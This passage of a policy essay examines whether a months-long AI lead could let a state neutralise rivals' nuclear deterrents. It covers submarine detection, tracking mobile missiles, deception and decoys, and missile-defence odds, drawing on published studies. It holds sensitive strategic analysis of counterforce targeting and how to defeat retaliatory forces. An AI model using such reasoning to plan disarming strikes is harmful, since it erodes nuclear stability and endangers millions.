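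*AI and International Security*, by OpenAI staff (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), uses the same tenfold figure in a thought experiment. It supposes that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. When the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. The paper avoids predicting dates.

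Knowing how to build a weapon is different from having it, though. Iraq lost to equipment that the coalition had already manufactured, tested and trained with. Pimpale notes that a new weapon may need a lot of energy and slow physical experiments, and may fail when first used outside a laboratory.

Aschenbrenner argues that robots would automate industry as well, so the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade. But a seven-month head start on such growth would leave the leader with only about 17 per cent more output than the follower. The industrial part of the argument therefore holds only if the lead lasts years or the follower can't automate its own factories. A lead of months would have to bring decisive advantage through something quicker to deploy, such as software.

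The claim about nuclear weapons has the least support. Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence could preemptively destroy a rival's deterrent, using better sensors, tiny drones and mass-produced missile interceptors. The Gulf War shows what a large technological lead can do to an army, which Goldstein and Salib already concede, but it isn't evidence for this claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

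In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. But these forecasts are not much evidence about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

Some disagreements about decisive advantage come from using one name for two outcomes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang separate them in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Subnuclear dominance means overwhelming superiority in every form of power short of nuclear weapons, while rivals keep their ability to retaliate. A strategic monopoly means complete power over the world's future, and it would end the nuclear balance. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of their argument, accepts that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction. It calls this "a high bar" but suggests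 several AI-enabled "superweapons" that might meet it. Hendrycks and colleagues are best known for proposing that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage, a strategy that depends on rivals taking the possibility of a monopoly seriously.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race to superintelligence but identify two conditions that the case for one depends on. First, military capability would have to improve very fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. Second, the improvement would have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. If only the first condition were met, the result would be subnuclear dominance.

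Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", which would appear suddenly and give whoever had it first a decisive edge. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million of the world's best programmers. His example of a wonder weapon was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would find and exploit so many weaknesses that the victim couldn't strike back.

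The name recalls the splendid first strike of nuclear strategy, but in Mitre's example the victim loses only its ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. Its submarines could still launch nuclear missiles unless the attack also reached nuclear command and control. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definitions, such a cyber capability is a weapon for subnuclear dominance.

In his testimony, Mitre also gave a reason to doubt that wonder weapons will be decisive. He said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. On this view, AI would shift the balance of power by broadly changing how armed forces work, and the state that adapts best would gain the most.

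Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more sceptical still. An army that disperses, hides and gives up ground when it must is very hard to break through, and "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AGI might find the easiest way through, but it would still be hard.

Pruet and colleagues suggest one way better planning could still have sudden effects. Moving supplies to a certain port might look sensible for ten moves and become a disaster on the eleventh. A planner who can see nine moves ahead will do it, while one who can see twelve will avoid it and may be able to lure an opponent into it. A small improvement in foresight could therefore make a large difference once it passes the depth of a typical trap. This seems plausible for a campaign with many moves, but it is less obvious what better foresight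 would do against a missile submarine whose crew has only one instruction to follow.

### What officials and laboratories expect

Several influential people and institutions have endorsed parts of the argument. Katzke and Futerman report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, which Pimpale quotes, describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Dominance *in* AI could mean only selling the best chips and models, so the phrase doesn't show that the American government expects AI to let it dominate other nuclear powers.

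The officials and laboratory leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed were more divided. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, stressed getting there first and turning AI into real advances as fast as possible. But Fitch's examples were fusion power and a $500 electric car, with which a country could "own the economy of the world". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said AI could by itself become a central driver of strategic stability. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought AI's effect on the military would depend mostly on how well the military absorbed it.

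Nobody Pruet and colleagues spoke to was confident that they could predict the outcome. Pruet and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether AI improves gradually or abruptly as developers put in more resources. A state can tolerate being behind if improvement is gradual, but even a small lead could be decisive if it is abrupt. They also describe a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity and ordinary in others. OpenAI has an obvious interest in governments believing that its products matter, but the paper mostly lists unknowns.

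The belief that an AI lead would bring decisive advantage can affect policy, whether or not it is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a new AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

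### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, every leading model from 2023 to late 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Other estimates are harder to compare. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In April, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China's best models were still behind by "several months or more". The forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* discusses a US government evaluation from May, and one participant objected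 that only the US government could run some of the tests. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This lag is a rough guide to China's position, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The Stanford figure and the others can both be right, because a 2.7 per cent difference in score may still take months to make up. Methods also differ in how they treat a single strong release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a trend line smooths out a sudden jump, which could understate a new Chinese model such as Kimi K3, while a snapshot is accurate only when it is taken.

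The best estimate of America's lead over China seems to be four to eight months. This estimate covers only released models, so the gap between companies' private models could be larger or smaller. The lead could also disappear suddenly. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key ideas or the finished system. Chan says that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services rather than to build AGI, so China may be doing better at adoption than one would guess from its models.

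### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was once the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. It first tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't do so until August 1949. If being first with a decisive technology brings world domination, the United States should have come close to it in those years.

The United States had few atomic bombs at first. Declassified figures put the stockpile at 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a fall of 30 to 40 per cent in Soviet industrial capacity, but didn't think this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union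 had defeated Germany despite losing roughly ten times that many people.

Some people wanted to attack anyway, before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who supported a preventive war at some point. Pimpale adds that senior officers did too, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, when the United States was still far ahead, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

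The American government tried to use its position to bargain instead. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin could see that the Soviet Union would be outvoted, and refused. In 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States flew in food and coal. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from going further, but it didn't make him give up anything important.

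American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one less than two months later, helped by information their spies had stolen. A government with an AI lead could easily make the same mistake. Stolen software would also be more useful to a rival than stolen bomb designs, because the rival could use it without first producing plutonium.

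In other ways an AI leader would be worse placed than the United States was. It would have a lead of months over a rival with similar systems rather than a monopoly. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China now has hundreds and Russia thousands. An AI leader would have to overcome those arsenals just to reach the position that the United States failed to exploit.

If it did overcome them, though, its position would be far stronger than America's in 1949. An America that had disarmed its rivals would hold thousands of warheads, most much more powerful than the bombs of the 1940s, and missiles that could deliver them within the hour. The lead might also grow by itself, because AI, unlike atomic bombs, helps people design better versions of it. At ten times the normal pace of research, seven months would bring as much progress as 70 months normally would, and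 the American monopoly lasted only 49.

Using an advantage gained through AI might also kill fewer people. Bostrom thought several things would dissuade a government from using a decisive advantage, including the risk, the difficulty of getting everyone to agree, and the number of people it would have to kill. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without a single death. Eisenhower's objection wouldn't apply to such a state, but its leaders would still have to trust an untried method.

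The leader might also have trouble using its advantage as a threat. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work even when the other side knows about them, from covert ones, which work only while the other side is unaware of them. After Hiroshima, for example, the Soviet Union knew what an atomic bomb could do but still couldn't stop one. The ability to exploit a hidden flaw in a rival's command network would be covert. If the leader revealed the flaw to back up a demand, the rival could repair it, so the leader might have to choose between attacking and getting nothing.

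## Could AI find hidden submarines and mobile missiles?

An attacker already knows where its rival's silos, ports and airfields are, but it would also have to find submarines at sea and missile trucks away from their bases. The ocean blocks most of the sensors that might reveal a submarine. A truck is often visible to passing satellites, but it may have moved by the time a warhead arrives.

### Why the sea hides submarines

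Radar is of little use underwater because seawater absorbs radio waves almost completely. Sound travels much further, especially at low frequencies, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives a detailed account of how well this works. Tom Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has worked on undersea warfare since 1985.

Passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the listener has to manoeuvre or compare several sensors to locate its source. Modern submarines also make very little noise, because their builders isolate the machinery from the hull and refine the propellers. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

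Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so they have time to leave.

Detection ranges vary widely with the submarine's speed and the type of sensor. Chinese naval researchers, whose figures Stefanick reproduces, estimated how far away American equipment could hear a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a passage near Okinawa about 250 km wide. They put the range of an array towed behind a ship at 1 to 6 km for a slow submarine and 3 to 49 km for a fast one. For a large array on the seabed, the ranges were 5 to 63 km for a slow submarine and 50 to 90 km for a fast one. Missile submarines don't need to move fast, so the figures for slow submarines matter more.

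Background noise makes listening harder still. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, the noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, shipping has recently been raising the noise by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in sound power.

### How long would a search take?

Even with a perfect sensor, a navy needs time to search an ocean. Stefanick works through a hypothetical American hunt for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea, roughly the area that Russia and China each use. Ten attack submarines split into pairs, and each pair searches a fifth of the area. Each submarine travels at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km, with no false alarms. A pair sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour and covers its share in about 63 days.

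A submarine that keeps moving may wander into water that the hunters have already checked. The chance of having found it after time t is then about

1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the time needed to sweep the area once. After one full sweep the chance is only 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes three times as long, or about 180 days in this example, and reaching 99 per cent takes more than four times as long.

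Under the same formula, if AI somehow increased the detection range from 10 km to 100 km, T would fall to about six days, and the hunters would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine within three weeks. That is still a long time for an attack that depends on surprise. American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times as large, so a similar hunt for them with the original sensors would take about five years.

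The calculation leaves out everything the defender might do. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected home waters, called bastions, where they can search for hunters with aircraft, seabed sensors and active sonar. If the defender's sensors would find a hunter at an average rate of a, and the hunter would find its target at an average rate of b, the chance that the defender finds the hunter first is a/(a + b). A defender with enough sensors to make a three times b would find the hunter first three times out of four.

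A navy could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from when it leaves port. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and Stefanick considers it the most plausible way to threaten missile submarines today. Following them is harder now because Russian and Chinese submarines are quieter. The defender also knows where a follower would have to wait, and a missile submarine can sail past a line of friendly sensors to detect anything following it.

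### Radar wakes, lasers, magnetism and drones

Submarines disturb the water as well as making noise. A submarine moving fast near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 cm high, and a radar satellite might detect their pattern. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that the radar would need its most detailed mode, which covers only a small area, so the operator would already have to know where to look. When the radar scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine travelling at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves.

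A submarine's turbulent wake can spread upwards and slightly change the sea surface some distance behind it. American and Soviet scientists studied this effect for decades. Chinese researchers, who simulated it more recently, found that a radar could sometimes identify the wake, but was much less likely to do so if the submarine was slow or deep, winds were high, or the radar was very far away relative to its speed. Stefanick knows of no evidence that satellites can reliably track missile submarines this way.

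Lidar uses laser light instead of radio waves, and light penetrates some way into clear water. A Chinese project called Guanlan caused alarm abroad when its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates that a satellite, moving at about 7 km a second, would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. At the minimum useful energy of one joule per pulse, that would take a 2-kilowatt laser, which is demanding but possible. Laser weapons start at about 10 kilowatts. Clouds are a more basic problem because they scatter the light, and on average they cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Other objects of a similar size would also produce false contacts.

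A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field too, and existing instruments can detect this from about 1 km away. Some people claim a range of 6 km for new quantum sensors, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 km it is only 1/216 as strong as at 1 km. An instrument that sensitive would be easy to fool with decoys. Even with a 6 km range, the sensor would be more useful for guarding a strait than for searching an ocean.

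Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to submarines. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* (2019), a primer from a Washington think tank, argues that mobile sensors and better data processing are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. But drones have limited endurance. Researchers at a Chinese naval academy calculated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which would take about 12 days, while missile submarines stay at sea for months. A diesel engine would extend a drone's range but make it easy to hear.

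Drones could take turns following a submarine, but each would have to call its replacement without being overheard. Stefanick assumes they could communicate over 10 km, which he considers generous. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean with a drone every 10 km would then require about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

He calls this impractical, and at today's prices it is. Automated factories might answer the cost part of his objection by making 100,000 drones affordable, but they wouldn't solve the communication problem. A signal loud enough to reach the next drone 10 km away would probably also reach the submarine and alert its crew to the drones.

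### What could AI do with the data?

Some improvements need no new hardware. Navies already collect sound recordings, radar images, magnetic readings and intercepted messages, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might combine them to pick out faint traces that people would miss. One promising method is to send the raw data from many sensors to a computer, which can detect a weak signal that appears in all of them, instead of processing each sensor's data separately. But the sensors would have to transmit far more data, over links that an enemy could jam or cut.

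Analysis can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor, and setting a detector to respond to weaker signals also produces more false alarms. Searching a large, noisy sea involves deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. Even a tiny error rate would produce a stream of false detections, which tracking software might join into convincing but false routes. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI could help keep false alarms below that density by lowering the error rate, but how much it helps depends on how much of the submarine's signal survives in the data.

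Neural networks have so far improved particular tasks, such as classifying underwater sounds, and do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics. They still perform worse as the signal fades into the background noise. They also need training data, which favours the defender, because a navy can record its own waters continuously and knows which of its own ships were there.

AI might also find submarines without detecting them at sea. Winter-Levy mentions hacking the systems that a state uses to track and communicate with its own fleet. If an attacker could read a rival's patrol schedules, most of the physics of detection discussed in this section would no longer matter. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely this is.

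### Will submarines stay hidden for 20 years?

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He is most confident about American submarines, which he calls "essentially invulnerable" at sea. He reasons that searching for submarines is difficult and easy to disrupt. He also expects new undersea technology to reach the United States, Russia and China at about the same time, and to help defenders more because sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home.

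A large AI lead would undermine the second reason. If only one country made the tenfold faster progress in undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagined, its rival would still have the advantage of working near its own coast, but with much older equipment. The first reason is less vulnerable to an AI lead, because faster research can't make seawater transparent to radar, although it could find an effect that nobody has thought of using. Stefanick himself thinks the United States should keep investigating such possibilities.

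Other experts disagree about whether submarines will become easier to find. *Transparent Oceans?*, one of a series of reports on missile submarines, argues in its subtitle that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable". In an earlier report in the series, the naval historian Norman Friedman expected submarines to become less vulnerable, because better knowledge of the oceans would also help their crews find good hiding places. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, describes AI combining data from drone ships, underwater drones, satellites and seabed cables to locate submarines in real time. It calls this "technically ambitious" for now but predicts that the obstacles will shrink. The Hoover Institution suggests that drones and quantum sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, a period that falls partly within Stefanick's 20 years.

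Stefanick's physical arguments are more specific than the pessimists' arguments, and they deserve more weight. But they rest on public information, and in the 1970s outside experts also mistakenly thought Soviet submarines were practically invulnerable.

### How far can a missile truck go?

Russia and China usually keep their missile trucks in garrisons and send them out when tension rises, according to Pimpale. Once a truck has left, an attacker has to keep finding it again. If the truck's top speed is v and the time since the last sighting is t, it could be anywhere within a circle of area

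π × (v × t)²

If a truck drives at 40 km/h, a ten-minute gap leaves about 140 square kilometres to search, and an hour-long gap leaves about 5,000. The table gives the area in square kilometres for other gaps and for a truck driving twice as fast.

| Time since last sighting | At 40 km/h | At 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 minutes | 140 | 560 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 | 5,030 |
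| 1 hour | 5,030 | 20,100 |
| 4 hours | 80,400 | 322,000 |

These are upper limits, because trucks mostly follow roads and roads bend. The area grows with the square of both speed and time, so if a defender doubles the speed of its trucks, it cancels what an attacker gains by halving the time between sightings.

In the published models, the attacker covers the whole area with nuclear warheads. Suppose three warheads were enough for the ten-minute circle. The one-hour circle is 36 times as large and would need 108. The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads, enough for 590 trucks in the first case and 16 in the second.

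A truck carrying a mobile missile can keep moving after an attacker launches, until the warhead lands. A land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Even if the attacker knew exactly where the truck was at launch, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres by the time the warhead arrived. The attacker could reduce this area by firing from a submarine close to the coast, or by using weapons that it can redirect in flight.

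### Watching from orbit

Satellites with cameras have become far cheaper and more numerous. The company Planet operates 21 SkySat satellites that together can photograph a given place about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. It plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and places on land have both only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran therefore think even continuous photography from orbit shouldn't seriously threaten nuclear forces.

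Radar works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite can use one mode to make detailed images of stationary objects and another to detect moving vehicles. A truck could avoid the second mode by stopping, but it would then show up in an image, so an attacker would want both modes.

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites. Building them and running them for 20 years would have cost $66 to $95 billion, and they could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Imaging it 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing roughly $1 billion.

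The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 to $10 million each, but each covers ground about 100 times more slowly than the large satellites in the 2007 study. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion, which is not much of a saving. The main advantage of the small satellites is shorter gaps between passes, because they can be spread out. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

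The other sources of information help direct the radar. Satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing its signal from several positions, so an attacker might learn where to look when a launcher's crew sends a message. Radar could then follow the vehicle, and image recognition could be used to check whether it is a launcher. AI would be valuable even without new satellites, because the United States already collects more imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine.

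Software that searches for mobile missile launchers has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 300,000 other large trucks, and a program correctly identifies 99 per cent of launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers. It would flag 99 launchers and 3,000 ordinary trucks. If the error rate for ordinary trucks fell to 0.01 per cent, it would raise only 30 false alarms, which people could check one by one. AI might well deliver this kind of improvement.

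A US Air Force experiment illustrates the danger of trusting such a program too soon. Developers had trained a program to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. The result was public by 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since, so the 25 per cent figure is weak evidence about current systems. The false confidence is more worrying, because an attacker would have few chances to check a program's estimates against a rival's wartime behaviour.

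### Seekers and hiders

In his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), the nuclear policy researcher Thomas MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites tracking mobile missile launchers. He calculated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position and used the results to plan model attacks on a major nuclear power and a weaker one. Tracking them required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, but the country hiding the launchers could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

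In a later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that previous studies had underestimated mobile missiles by assuming that their crews would operate them badly. Real crews can choose when to move. Lalwani, who discussed MacDonald's work with 80,000 Hours, gave the example of short trips at night or under heavy cloud. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, crews can also move in the gaps between passes, although these gaps close as the number of satellites grows.

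Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that an American radar system could persistently track China's truck-mounted DF-31 missiles, but thought their survival was still not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads. With enough warheads, an attacker can make up for poor information by hitting larger areas. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) goes further and argues that advanced technology is giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

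Much depends on which countermeasures a defender adopts. Few of them have published prices, but their costs clearly differ in size and kind.

| Countermeasure | Effect | Cost or drawback for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater loudspeakers playing submarine noise | Create false contacts for hunters to investigate | Cheap, since a looped recording is enough |
| Protected home waters | Let the defender hunt the hunters | Tie up ships, aircraft and attack submarines; China planned to spend about $300 million on a seabed sensor network |
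| Decoy trucks | Multiply the number of areas to strike | Need vehicles and drivers that behave like real ones |
| Netting over roads | Hides movement | Cheap, but works only where somebody has put it up |
| Tunnels | Hide trucks completely | Need construction, and the entrances don't move |
| Jamming | Blinds radar or fills its images with false targets | Convincing false targets require precise knowledge of the satellite's position |
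| Faster driving | Doubling the speed quadruples the search area | Makes trucks easier for moving-target radar to pick out |
| Attacks on satellites | Open gaps in coverage | Highly provocative, so more likely in war than in peacetime |

Decoys can be especially effective against an attacker with a limited number of warheads. In the earlier example, destroying 100 trucks at three warheads each would take 300 warheads. If every real truck had nine indistinguishable decoys, the attacker would need 3,000, well above the number the United States has deployed.

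In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to build a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even with the best satellite photographs, no one could have told these launchers from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. The disguise would fail if satellites tracked a launcher continuously from its base, so it depends on at least one gap in coverage.

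### Does AI help the hider as much as the seeker?

RAND researchers Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested in 2019 that deception might turn out to be AI's "killer app" in war. Stefanick takes up their idea when discussing submarines. A system that has learned to recognize a launcher's radio traffic or a submarine's engine noise can also produce convincing imitations. Each improvement in detection makes the seeker rely on more data, which gives the hider more to falsify.

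The hider also has an easier task in some respects, because it only has to leave the attacker unsure where some of the weapons are, while the attacker needs to know where nearly all of them are. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple and cheap to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one, with AI generating the messages. They also describe experiments in which changes to an image too small for people to see made a neural network misclassify it. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, so a hider might be able to defeat a recognition program without knowing how it works.

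States can save their best deception methods for wartime. If Russia never practises with its full set of decoys in view of satellites, an American AI program has no examples to learn from.

Deception may not keep up with a much more advanced opponent. A recording of a submarine imitates its sound but not its magnetic field or wake, so an attacker that combined several kinds of sensor could reject many simple decoys. Decoys that could fool every sensor at once would cost more. A hider with weaker AI might also misjudge what would fool the attacker's systems. Stefanick expects AI to improve undersea decoys without revolutionising them, partly because simple ones already work well. The argument that AI helps deception at least as much as detection seems sound when the two sides have similar AI. When the attacker is far ahead, the hider's best protection may come from netting, tunnels and speed,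 which don't depend on good AI.

Pimpale's case for the attacker is mostly about cost. Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could let a leading state locate both submarines and mobile launchers. Satellite surveillance constellations are among the key technologies. They rely on known methods, and AI would make them affordable by automating most of the design and production work and cutting unit costs by orders of magnitude.

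This seriously challenges MacDonald's conclusion about missile trucks. If costs fell a hundredfold, his few hundred billion dollars would become a few billion, and the attacker could buy enough satellites to close most of the gaps in which trucks now move. Pimpale thinks such a network could find most launchers even after they had dispersed, but concedes that the defender could relatively quickly build decoys and tunnels, which satellites can't see into.

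The argument from cost is much weaker for submarines. A thousand radar satellites would pass over a submarine more often than ten would, but the extra passes don't help if the submarine is slow and deep enough to leave no detectable trace on the surface. To find it, the attacker would need a new physical method of detection or a very large number of sensors in the water.

Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. Cheap satellites would contribute least to such an attack, because the missile trucks would be in their garrisons and the attacker wouldn't need to track them. Only a handful of submarines would be at sea, and success would depend on finding them without the defender noticing, probably by following them from port.

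## Could AI make missile defence good enough?

If a surprise attack missed one Russian submarine, its crew could reply with 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) gives these figures for a single submarine firing without authorisation. The attacker could then save its cities only by shooting the warheads down. Pimpale thinks the idea of a disarming strike depends on this ability, since even a well-executed strike would probably miss something.

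### Three chances to stop a missile

A missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, 11,000 km away. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases.

| Phase | Length | What the defence must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | Hit the rocket while its engines burn | The interceptor must start within about 500 km and launch almost at once |
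| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | Hit a warhead about a metre long as it coasts through space | Decoys and debris follow the same path |
| Terminal | Under a minute | Hit the warhead as it falls through the atmosphere | Each site can protect only a small area, such as one city |

During the boost phase, the missile is a single bright target that hasn't yet released its warheads. But interceptors on land or at sea can't get close enough to missiles rising from deep inside Russia or China, so most proposals put the interceptors in orbit. The midcourse phase gives the defence much more time, but there is no air in space to slow light objects, so a foil decoy balloon travels as fast as a warhead. The atmosphere strips the balloons away about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

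### What the American system has shown

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only US system for defending the mainland against intercontinental ballistic missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that steers into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision. The interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

Twenty tests is a small sample, so the true success rate under test conditions could plausibly be from a third to three-quarters. The conditions were also generous. Only two tests used simulated warheads from missiles of intercontinental range. For every successful test, the organisers picked a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and told the interceptor in advance which to look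 for. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a few missiles that use simple countermeasures, but the American Physical Society expects it to do badly in a real attack.

Israel's defences have a better record, but in easier circumstances. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half of them failed on their own. Israel and its partners, who had advance warning, seem to have shot down 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead. They also carried conventional explosives, so Israel could tolerate some getting through.

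### How many warheads would get through?

Suppose each shot succeeds with probability p, and one shot's success doesn't affect another's. If the defence fires n interceptors at a warhead, the chance that the warhead gets through is

(1 − p)^n

If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, the chance that a warhead survives four shots is 0.45^4, or about 4 per cent. At four shots per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 37 per cent.

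Even a much better defence would struggle against a larger attack. A defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of 50. The table shows the chance that nothing gets through for attacks of different sizes. For comparison, about 180 Russian warheads survived in Pimpale's hypothetical first strike, and Russia's whole deployed force is about 1,800.

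| Incoming warheads | Defence stops each 96% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 13% | 61% | 95% |
| 180 | Under 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| 1,800 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 17% |

The defence could engage more warheads by firing one interceptor at a time and firing again only after a miss. With a 55 per cent chance per shot and a limit of four, this would use an average of 1.7 interceptors per warhead, so 44 interceptors could engage about 25 warheads instead of 11. But the United States has never tested its system this way, and it doesn't appear to have sensors that could reliably confirm a hit.

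All these calculations assume that shots fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. A design flaw shared by four interceptors can make all four miss. If the first one mistakes a balloon for the warhead, the next three probably will too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools every interceptor, the chance of failure can never fall below 10 per cent, however many interceptors the defence buys. And if the decoy works, all 11 warheads in the earlier example get through, not just one.

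### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States from missiles of every kind launched by any country. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants a more modest first stage in place by 2028. It is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders, mostly using equipment the Pentagon already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet.

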